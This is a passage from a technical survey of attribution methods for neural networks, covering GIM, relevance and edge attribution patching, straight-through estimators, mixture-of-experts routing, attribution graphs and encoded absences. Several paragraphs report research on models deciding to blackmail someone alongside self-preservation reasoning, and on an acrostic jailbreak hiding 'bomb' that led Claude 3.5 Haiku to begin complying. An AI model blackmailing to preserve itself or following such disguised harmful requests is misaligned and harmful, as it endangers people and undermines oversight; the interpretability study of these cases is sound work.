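Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes three rules of backpropagation but not the model's forward computation. To address self-repair, it recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, dividing all scores by T = 2 before the softmax. This makes the weights more equal, so positions with different values count for more in the formula.

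With scores of (0, 0, −6), for example, the weights are about (0.499, 0.499, 0.001), and the formula gives position 1 a gradient of 0.0006. At T = 2 the weights become (0.488, 0.488, 0.024), and the same formula gives 0.012, about 19 times as much. Edin and colleagues chose this rule by experiment because it approximated the effect of removing several scores together. The rule assumes that an intervention always affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive.

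GIM's second change concerns layer normalization, which also creates redundancy. Suppose two components each add (3, 0) to a token's vector, and normalization rescales the sum, (6, 0), to (1, 0). Removing either component leaves (3, 0), which also rescales to (1, 0), so both components get a gradient of zero. GIM treats the divisor, here 6, as a constant during the backward pass, which credits each component with half the output. Nanda had already recommended the same treatment for attribution patching.

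The third change corrects overestimates. If a query equals 4X and a key equals 5X, their product at X = 3 is 12 · 15 = 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is a drop of 360, because it adds the full effect through the query to the full effect through the key. GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities. Halving is too large a correction for a component that affects mainly the query or mainly the key.

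*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, called relevance patching. It keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among earlier components using a set rule for each type of operation. For GELU, z · Φ(z), the rule treats Φ(z) as a constant, so the coefficient is Φ(z) instead of the slope. At z = −0.75, near GELU's minimum, the slope is about 0.001, but the coefficient is 0.23.

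This coefficient is the average slope between 0 and z, which is what DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would give with a reference value of 0. It doesn't help with strongly inactive neurons, since at z = −5 it is only 0.0000003. For ReLU, the same rule would reproduce the ordinary gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task. In this task a model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. The correlations with the true effects included:

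| Model | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: relevance patching | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

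Plain attribution patching was already accurate for attention outputs in most of these models but very poor for some feed-forward outputs. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so the improvement came from the rules for normalization, activation functions and gates, not from fixing saturated attention. Neither method did well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

Relevance patching also works for single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used it to select neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and used ten backward passes instead of one. This version of relevance patching also treats the attention weights as constants, so no gradient reaches the queries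 and keys through them.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Integrated gradients also has a counterpart for components, which usually scores edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges as a circuit, a small part of the model that should produce the behaviour by itself.

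A circuit is tested by running the model on the clean prompt while replacing the activations on all edges outside the circuit with those from the reference prompt. Faithfulness is 1 if the behaviour is as strong as in the full model and 0 if it is only as strong as on the reference prompt.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that edge attribution patching can give a gradient of exactly zero for every edge, however important. This happens when the metric is the KL divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and the normal ones, which is a convenient measure of any behaviour. The divergence is 0 before any patching and can never be negative, so the clean run is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

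EAP-IG averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts' word vectors, usually five. At these blends, the divergence is no longer at its minimum. A related version blends the activations inside the model instead. According to *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the number of passes this version needs grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. With 5 steps and 32 layers, it would take roughly 160 passes instead of 5.

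Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. In the capital-country task, the prompt is "Tirana, the capital of", the correct continuation is "Albania", and the reference prompt names another capital. EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP's at every circuit size.

On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP missed the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block, which is essential for this task and which the other methods scored highly. Many of the attention heads that EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the procedure removed them, leaving nothing at 100 and 200 edges. A few false negatives can therefore make a whole circuit useless, even if most other edges have reasonable scores.

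On the indirect-object task, circuits from activation patching quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute EAP-IG's shortfall to saturation along the straight line between the prompts, over which it averages gradients. For one edge on this task, the gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the line, so much of the average came from flat regions. Their method instead chooses each step of the path so that the model's output moves as quickly as possible toward its output on the reference prompt.

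With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, they report:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect objects | Faithfulness, later years | Time, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the later-years task, the model must complete a sentence about a war or contract with an end year later than the start year. All three methods do well there, so the compute-heavy path matters mainly on the harder task. On capital-country, Zhang and colleagues found that EAP did poorly as circuits became smaller and that EAP-GP was only slightly better than EAP-IG.

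Averaging the gradient more accurately, by using more than five steps, sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits less faithful, possibly because gradients become unstable near the end of the path. The proof of completeness for integrated gradients doesn't apply to EAP-IG or EAP-GP, because both multiply an average gradient by the full change in a component's activation. This product equals the integral only if the activation moves in a straight line at constant speed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction instead.

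### Benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests these methods on several models and tasks. Its main score, CPR, keeps different shares of the model's components, from 0.1% to 100%, and takes the area under the faithfulness curve. Edin and colleagues report these scores for edges:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average of 11 tests |
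|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |

On indirect object identification with Qwen-2.5, EAP did no better than a random ordering of edges, while activation patching did much better, so EAP's poor result clearly came from the gradient estimate. On multiple choice, EAP and activation patching had the same score, so measuring each edge's effect exactly would not have helped. GIM scored almost three times as high. This pattern would be expected if edges compensate for each other, although the score can also rise for other reasons.

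One such reason is that CPR has no upper limit. A circuit scores above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which it can do by leaving out components that work against that answer. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on the benchmark's second score, which measures how closely circuits match the full model and ignores the signs of the attributions. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's lead on CPR may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. If so, the lead is weak evidence that GIM finds components that EAP-IG misses.

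In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) add that CPR gives little weight to small circuits, the ones researchers most want. Their method averages 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. It learns a ranking of components by training. Each training step picks a random number k, partly patches the components outside the current top k, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the behaviour. Because each step patches many components at once, a component can gain credit when its backups are patched too. The method still uses gradients, but takes them at many partly patched states of the model instead of only at the clean one.

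### How much saturated attention matters

GIM's own results raise doubts about how much saturated or redundant attention matters in practice. Edin and colleagues removed each of its three changes in turn and measured how well the method identified important words in a prompt. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls without the highest-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. Averaged over their six datasets and five models, the results are:

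| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature, the only change aimed at attention self-repair, contributes by far the least. Halving products contributes the most on both measures, and it corrects an overestimate rather than a zero gradient. Edin and colleagues expect improvements on this task to carry over to circuits, but they did not repeat the comparison on circuits.

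Arora, Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared rankings of whole components. The gradient methods that performed poorly ranked feed-forward blocks differently from *Matryoshka Attribution* and attention heads similarly. This fits the correlations for relevance patching, where the largest errors were also in feed-forward outputs. But neither comparison scored queries and keys separately, and Kramár and colleagues found most of the false negatives in those components. Saturated attention is probably less of a concern when identifying which heads matter than when explaining why a head reads from a particular token.

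It is also unclear whether EAP-IG works because it avoids zero gradients. If that were the reason, its estimates should be closer to the true effects than EAP's. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but their total error was not consistently smaller. EAP-IG also agreed with activation patching more than EAP did about which edges matter most, but only within roughly the top 50. Its advantage seems to come from ranking a few critical edges correctly.

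Methods that correct for these problems still identify different components as important. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. When circuits were built from each method's top 10% of components, the two circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. In the two Gemma 2 models, over 93% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were feed-forward blocks, leaving almost no attention heads.

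## Operations that gradients cannot pass through

The function r = round(3x) rounds 3x to the nearest whole number. It equals 1 at x = 0.4 and 2 at x = 0.6, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. As with any step function, taking the gradient at other inputs or averaging gradients along a path does not reveal the change.

Quantized models round numbers to save memory and compute. With a step size of s, they replace a value v with s · round(v/s), so 0.23 becomes 0.2 if s is 0.1. Rounding only the weights doesn't interfere with attribution, because the rounded weights are constants, and y = 0.2x still has a slope of 0.2. Rounding activations does, because it makes the slope zero along every path through them. Using the unrounded version avoids the zeros, but it gives the gradients of a different model.

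### Straight-through estimators

Training needs a nonzero gradient to get past such steps, and the usual solution is a straight-through estimator. It computes the hard step exactly on the forward pass but substitutes an invented slope on the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which named the method, credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. For the rounding example, the code would compute

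r = stopgrad(round(3x) − 3x) + 3x

The stop-gradient instruction leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. For example, stop_gradient(y − 3x) + 3x always equals y, but the software computes its slope with respect to x as 3. At x = 0.4 and y = 1, the formula gives −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.

That slope is the slope of 3x, not of the rounded function. It matches the overall trend, so it correctly predicts that r will rise by 30 if x goes from 0.4 to 10.4. Over short distances it is unreliable. From 0.4 to 0.45 it predicts a rise of 0.15, but r doesn't change, and from 0.4 to 0.6 it predicts a rise of 0.6, but r rises by 1.

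The estimated slope can even have the wrong sign if later layers are nonlinear. Suppose y = r − 2r² and x = 0.1, where r and y are both 0. The estimated slope is 3, which predicts that y will rise by 0.3 if x moves to 0.2. Instead, r becomes 1 and y falls to −1. According to the 2013 paper, the estimator is biased, and the correct sign is no longer guaranteed once the gradient passes back through several layers.

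Training can tolerate a substitute slope. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that an optimizer needs only a useful direction, not an exact gradient. An attribution must be more accurate because the number itself is the result, and that number depends on which substitute slope is chosen. In tests on networks with random binary units, *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) found that a popular substitute slope made the gradient estimates far less accurate because it didn't match the units' randomness.

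### How JumpReLU learns its threshold

A JumpReLU sparse autoencoder computes each feature's activation as z · H(z − θ), where H is the step function and θ is the feature's learned threshold. On a single input, a small change in θ does not change the activation unless θ crosses z, so the gradient for θ is zero.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that the average loss over many inputs does have a slope, because raising θ slightly switches the feature off on the inputs just above the threshold:

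d(average loss)/dθ = p(θ) · (average of 2θ(d · r) at the threshold − λ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, d is the feature's direction, r is now the reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. The first term in the brackets is how much worse the reconstruction gets when the feature turns off, and λ is the penalty that turning it off removes.

To estimate this slope, they give the activation an invented derivative with respect to θ, equal to −θ/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, θ is 1 and ε is 0.1. The invented derivative is then −10 on the 5% of inputs with z between 0.95 and 1.05, and 0 on the rest, so it averages −0.5. The feature's average activation changes at exactly this rate as θ rises, even though −10 is not the true derivative on any input. A larger ε makes the estimate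 more biased, and a smaller one makes it noisier.

The method works well for training. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way reconstructed their inputs at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. But the invented derivative is correct only on average, so it cannot explain what happens on one input. The ordinary gradient of a trained JumpReLU SAE doesn't include the jump either. With θ = 1, moving z from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the activation from 0 to 1.1, but the slope at 0.9 is 0.

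### Experts that the router doesn't select

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many separate ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and runs 8. A router gives every expert a score zᵢ, softmax turns the scores into weights gᵢ, and the layer adds up the outputs of the k highest-scoring experts:

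y = Σ over selected i of gᵢEᵢ(x)

An unselected expert is missing from this sum, so neither its output nor its internal weights get any gradient. Its router score can still get one, because raising one score lowers all the other softmax weights. For an unselected expert j,

∂y/∂zⱼ = −gⱼ · y

This gradient does not contain Eⱼ(x), so it doesn't depend on what the expert would output if the router selected it. For example, if two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and outputs of 1 and 5, and the router selects only one, the first has a weight of 0.525 and y = 0.525. Based on the gradient, raising the second score by 0.2 should lower y by about 0.05. But the router switches to the second expert, and y rises to 2.62. The gradient would be the same if the second expert's output were −5.

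Some models apply the softmax only to the selected experts' scores. The unselected scores then get a gradient of exactly zero. If k is 1, the selected weight is always 1, so the router gets no gradient.

According to *GRIN* (2024), conventional training treats the selection as a constant and learns only from the gradient through the weights. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that uses a straight-through estimator instead. Its forward pass selects experts as usual, but its backward pass uses the slopes of a softmax over all of them, so every expert's score gets an update. These updates still combine information only from the experts that ran. Including Eⱼ(x) would require running expert j, and running every expert would eliminate the compute savings the design is meant to provide.

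Another option is to choose experts at random during training. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) samples a set of experts in each layer and gets an unbiased gradient estimate from one forward pass. An expert left out of one sample is selected in others, much as an inactive neuron fires on other inputs.

### Attribution through routing

Explaining the router's scores instead of the layer's output makes the selection step less of an obstacle, because the router scores every expert before selecting any. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) splits each score into contributions from earlier components. A score is the dot product of a fixed vector for the expert and the token's normalized vector. Before normalization, the token's vector is a sum of earlier outputs, so the split only requires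 treating the normalization's divisor as a constant. The paper measures a component's influence by how much its contributions vary between experts, since adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the ranking. In four open models, earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced routing more than attention layers did.

Whether a contribution changes the selection depends on how close the decision was. A contribution of 0.3 can change it if the last selected expert leads the best excluded one by 0.1, but not if it leads by 2. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, study this margin in models whose routers share a small memory. Each layer adds to the memory, so they can calculate its direct contribution to any later margin exactly. But when they removed an addition and reran the model, multiplying the addition by the margin's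 gradient predicted the result better than the direct contribution did. Gradients can thus be useful for routing when the target is the continuous margin instead of the selection.

Interventions on experts also miss some effects. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) add noise to the subject of a factual prompt, restore one expert's normal contribution and measure how far the right answer recovers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert accounted for 51% of the recovery that came from restoring its whole layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they selected helped less than other active experts did, and the evidence suggested that recovery depended on the selected pair as a whole. Both results assume fixed routing, so an unselected expert contributes zero by definition, and the test doesn't measure which expert would take over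 if routing were recomputed.

Counting how often the router uses each expert cannot replace an intervention. *From Observation to Intervention* tested routing statistics in three models and found that none of the statistics predicted how much an expert mattered causally. An expert's general topic is also a poor guide to what it would have done if selected. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 SAE features that best predicted the expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. The features formed 11.3 groups per expert on average. An expert with a single topic would have one group, and random features would form about 16.6.

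### Sampling words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) describes this choice as a function of a random number u between 0 and 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, any u below 0.6 gives "yes". With u = 0.55, lowering the probability of "yes" to 0.58 still gives "yes", but lowering it to 0.5 gives "no", which may change everything the model writes afterwards.

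A gradient from the answer back to the prompt therefore includes the prompt's effect on the model's activations as it processes the stored text, but not the prompt's effect on which words the model generated.

Most attribution methods for reasoning work within this limit and explain a fixed text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much masking part of the prompt lowers the probability of a stored response, then divides the change among the masked tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it uses finite differences instead of local slopes, so it can handle saturation. In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, it scored best on 10 of 13 tasks. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients and estimates how each part of a given reasoning text affects the probability of later parts. The number of forward passes grows only linearly with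 the number of parts. Neither method measures what the model would have written if the prompt or earlier reasoning had been different.

The influence that gradients miss can be substantial. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, it must have affected the answer through the words it had led the model to write, a path that gradients cannot pass through.

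### Resampling instead of differentiating

The same approach can score individual sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compares the final answers from 100 continuations that keep a sentence with those from 100 where the model writes a new sentence in its place. It counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, and scores the sentence by the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

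They applied this to 20 solutions of difficult mathematics problems. Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences in which it calculated. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranked calculations highest. Calculations score lower under resampling because the model would often have done the same calculation anyway.

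The method takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence requires about 14,400 per solution. The scores are also noisy, since with 100 samples, the estimated frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Replacing one sentence can also miss its importance if the model makes the same point again later, just as patching one of two redundant attention positions shows no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the text. They tested this on scenarios in which models decide to blackmail someone. Every type of sentence had roughly the same measured importance when they replaced single sentences. When they removed whole ideas, plans stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision.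 Continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of removing the idea.

### Attention patterns held constant

Analysts also block gradients on purpose. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, show how features lead to a model's output on one prompt. The features come from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the feed-forward blocks' outputs from a few active features. To calculate the connections between features, the method stops gradients at the feed-forward outputs, the attention weights and the normalization divisors. The remaining computation is linear, so a feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming connections.

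The graphs can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. The gradient through the attention weights is zero here by design, even when attention is evenly spread, whereas a saturated softmax only makes it tiny.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier word "Sally" directly to the output. It omits the interesting step, which is how the model found that word, presumably by looking for a name that had followed "Aunt" before.

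Their other example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the label of option B but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found many prompts like these and consider the graphs "essentially useless" on them.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in the missing step by explaining the attention score before the softmax. The query and the key whose dot product gives this score are both linear functions of their tokens' vectors. If SAEs break the two vectors into features with activations aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, multiplying out gives

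score = Σ over i, j of aᵢbⱼ · (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

where W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and no derivative of the softmax is involved. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph, to identify which heads need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, an earlier group of heads copies information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the attention-score calculations of 3–10% of the heads. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally". They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze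 the attention of all the others, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice between options. Moving the features from B to another option changed the model's answer. It remained unclear how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs to the "correct answer" features.

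If two tokens each have 100 active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs to rank for a single head. The scores don't fully explain the attention weights, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and finding such cases still requires manual inspection.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer and calculated connections only between neighbouring layers. Those connections pass through the model's real feed-forward blocks, which are nonlinear, so the method has to use local gradients there. The new graphs can explain attention, but their connections through feed-forward blocks may hold only for very small changes.

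## Inactive features and information carried by absence

A network's output can depend on a unit staying silent. Take a unit q that detects an input v, and a unit h that receives a constant p = 1 and a weight of −2 from q:

q = ReLU(v − 1)

h = ReLU(p − 2q)

At v = 0, q is inactive and h is 1. At v = 2, q is 1, the pre-activation of h is −1, and h turns off. So h is 1 only because v is absent, but the gradient at v = 0 gives no sign of this:

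| v | q | Pre-activation of h | h | Slope of h with respect to v | Slope of its pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The slope of h shows the suppression only when v is between 1 and 1.5. Above 1.5, h is off, and only the slope of its pre-activation shows the suppression.

Gradient-based attribution can miss an absent feature even outside flat regions. If q were equal to v, the slope of h at v = 0 would be −2, but gradient times input would still give v a score of −2 · 0 = 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of v = 0 would also give v a score of 0, because the input and the baseline don't differ in v. The gradient is correct here, and both methods miss v because they are applied only to an input that lacks it.

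A better average of gradients can fix that only if it includes points that contain v. In the original example, integrated gradients works with a baseline of v = 2. The average slope of h between v = 2 and v = 0 is −0.5 and the change in v is −2, so v gets a score of 1, which is the whole output.

### The known-entity circuit

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. For the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it outputs an apology and no sport. Ameisen and colleagues trace the difference to features for known people and known answers, which suppress a group of "can't answer" features.

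Features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" features by default. Michael Jordan's name turns them off, but they stay on for Michael Batkin's. Outside the chat format, the model guesses, completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

Experiments on the model mostly support this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

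Features that fail to fire also help to explain some false answers. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active on his name, which reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly. Suppressing those known-entity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

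An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), used SAEs to find similar features, directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the model decline questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The SAEs were trained on the base model, but steering along their directions also changed whether the chat version refused to answer, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

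*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search through 32,768 SAE features for markers of refusals and of wrong answers. One feature promoted the word "As", which opened the refusals. The strongest features for wrong answers reflected only topic, phrasing and format. This would be expected if wrong answers have no marker of their own and occur when the refusal features are inactive, but a dictionary that had failed to learn such a marker would give the same result.

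### Why attribution graphs leave out suppressed features

In an attribution graph, the connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight between them. If s is inactive, every connection from it is zero, however large w is. The graph also leaves out inactive features as targets, so the connections that suppressed them disappear too.

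Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +5 from assistant features and −7 from known-entity features. Its pre-activation is −2 and its activation is 0, so the graph leaves it out. An analyst who adds it by hand will see both the +5 and the −7, because the method calculates connections to the pre-activation, where the slope isn't zero. The feature is missing because it is inactive, not because of a zero gradient, so the analyst has to know which feature to add.

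Not every inactive feature is worth adding. A feature for Portuguese grammar is probably also inactive on the Jordan question, but only because nothing activates it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for image generators, distinguishes suppression from lack of activation by looking at negative connections. On prompts about dogs, one active feature has such connections, and the paper hypothesizes that it suppresses cat features. Switching the picture from one animal to another required changing both the features that were present and those suppressing the other animal.

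### Searching among millions of silent features

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. They kept features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair, so a feature that is inactive on the Jordan question but active on the Batkin question is an obvious candidate.

The same strategy helped with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, and the graph could not show why it hadn't refused at once. Comparing the prompt with an openly harmful request revealed two refusal-related features that were only weakly active on the decoded word, at about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the harmful request. Strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature on that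 word could make the model refuse immediately.

Contrasting prompts requires the analyst to already suspect what matters in order to write the second prompt. This is a limitation because attribution graphs are useful largely for revealing mechanisms that nobody had thought of. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open search that removes active features and looks for inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from firing.

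Finding the inactive features that would switch on if an active one were removed is difficult because there are so many features. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. A 20-token prompt would have about 4,700 active features, so removing each one in turn would take about 4,700 runs, each with 30 million features to check at every position. Many of the features that switched on would be irrelevant to the answer.

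The search would also miss features with several suppressors. If a feature gets +5 from one source and −6 from each of two others, removing either suppressor still leaves it at −1. Testing all pairs of 4,700 features would take about 11 million runs.

Looking at the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt, seems like a way around this. But with millions of features sharing the same activation space, many pairs have large weights by accident and never affect the model's behaviour. To remove these, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight w by a measure of how often the two features fire together:

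adjusted weight = w · (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

If s always suppresses t, the two are never active together. The average of aₛaₜ is then 0, which makes the adjusted weight 0 even if w is −10. The filter therefore removes the most consistent suppression along with the accidental weights.

Combining prompts may be more promising. In their part of a 2025 review by several research groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts and leave merging several graphs to future work. A merged graph could include a feature that is active on any of its prompts and show what suppresses it on the others. It would still miss features that none of the chosen prompts activate.

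### Encoded absences in image classifiers

Image classifiers have the same problem, since photos of one dog breed rarely contain the features of another. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence by an intervention. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if adding the concept lowers its activation:

activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without it)

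Such a neuron needs a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and a source of positive input to keep it active when the concept is absent. The unit h has both. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a bias.

Ordinary attribution explains a class using images of that class. If a network recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, attribution has no such snout to highlight in a photo of a setter. Synthesising an image that maximises the setter neuron's activation doesn't help, because that image will also lack the snout. Many methods also report only the size of a score, so even when the suppressing concept is in the image, its negative effect looks the same as a positive one.

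Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first, non-target attribution, calculates the scores for one class on images of other classes. For example, it would explain the "setter" output on a photo of a spaniel, where a snout that suppresses that output should get a negative score. The second is to search for the input that minimises a neuron's pre-activation instead of the one that maximises it. The search has to use the pre-activation because a ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into 0.

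They first tested this on a small network built by hand to imitate motion detection in fruit flies. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, and the other averages the two. For the first output, integrated gradients and the most strongly activating image patch both showed only left-to-right motion. Non-target attribution gave right-to-left motion a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed this motion. For the averaging output, the lowest activation was 0, which correctly indicated that nothing suppressed it.

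Integrated gradients is designed to handle saturation, but it missed the suppression because the input sequence contained no right-to-left motion. Applying the same method to a different sequence revealed the suppression.

### How common encoded absences are

To test larger networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photos that most strongly activated each channel (a group of units that apply the same weights across the image) in the last layer. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each photo and measured the average activation:

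| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

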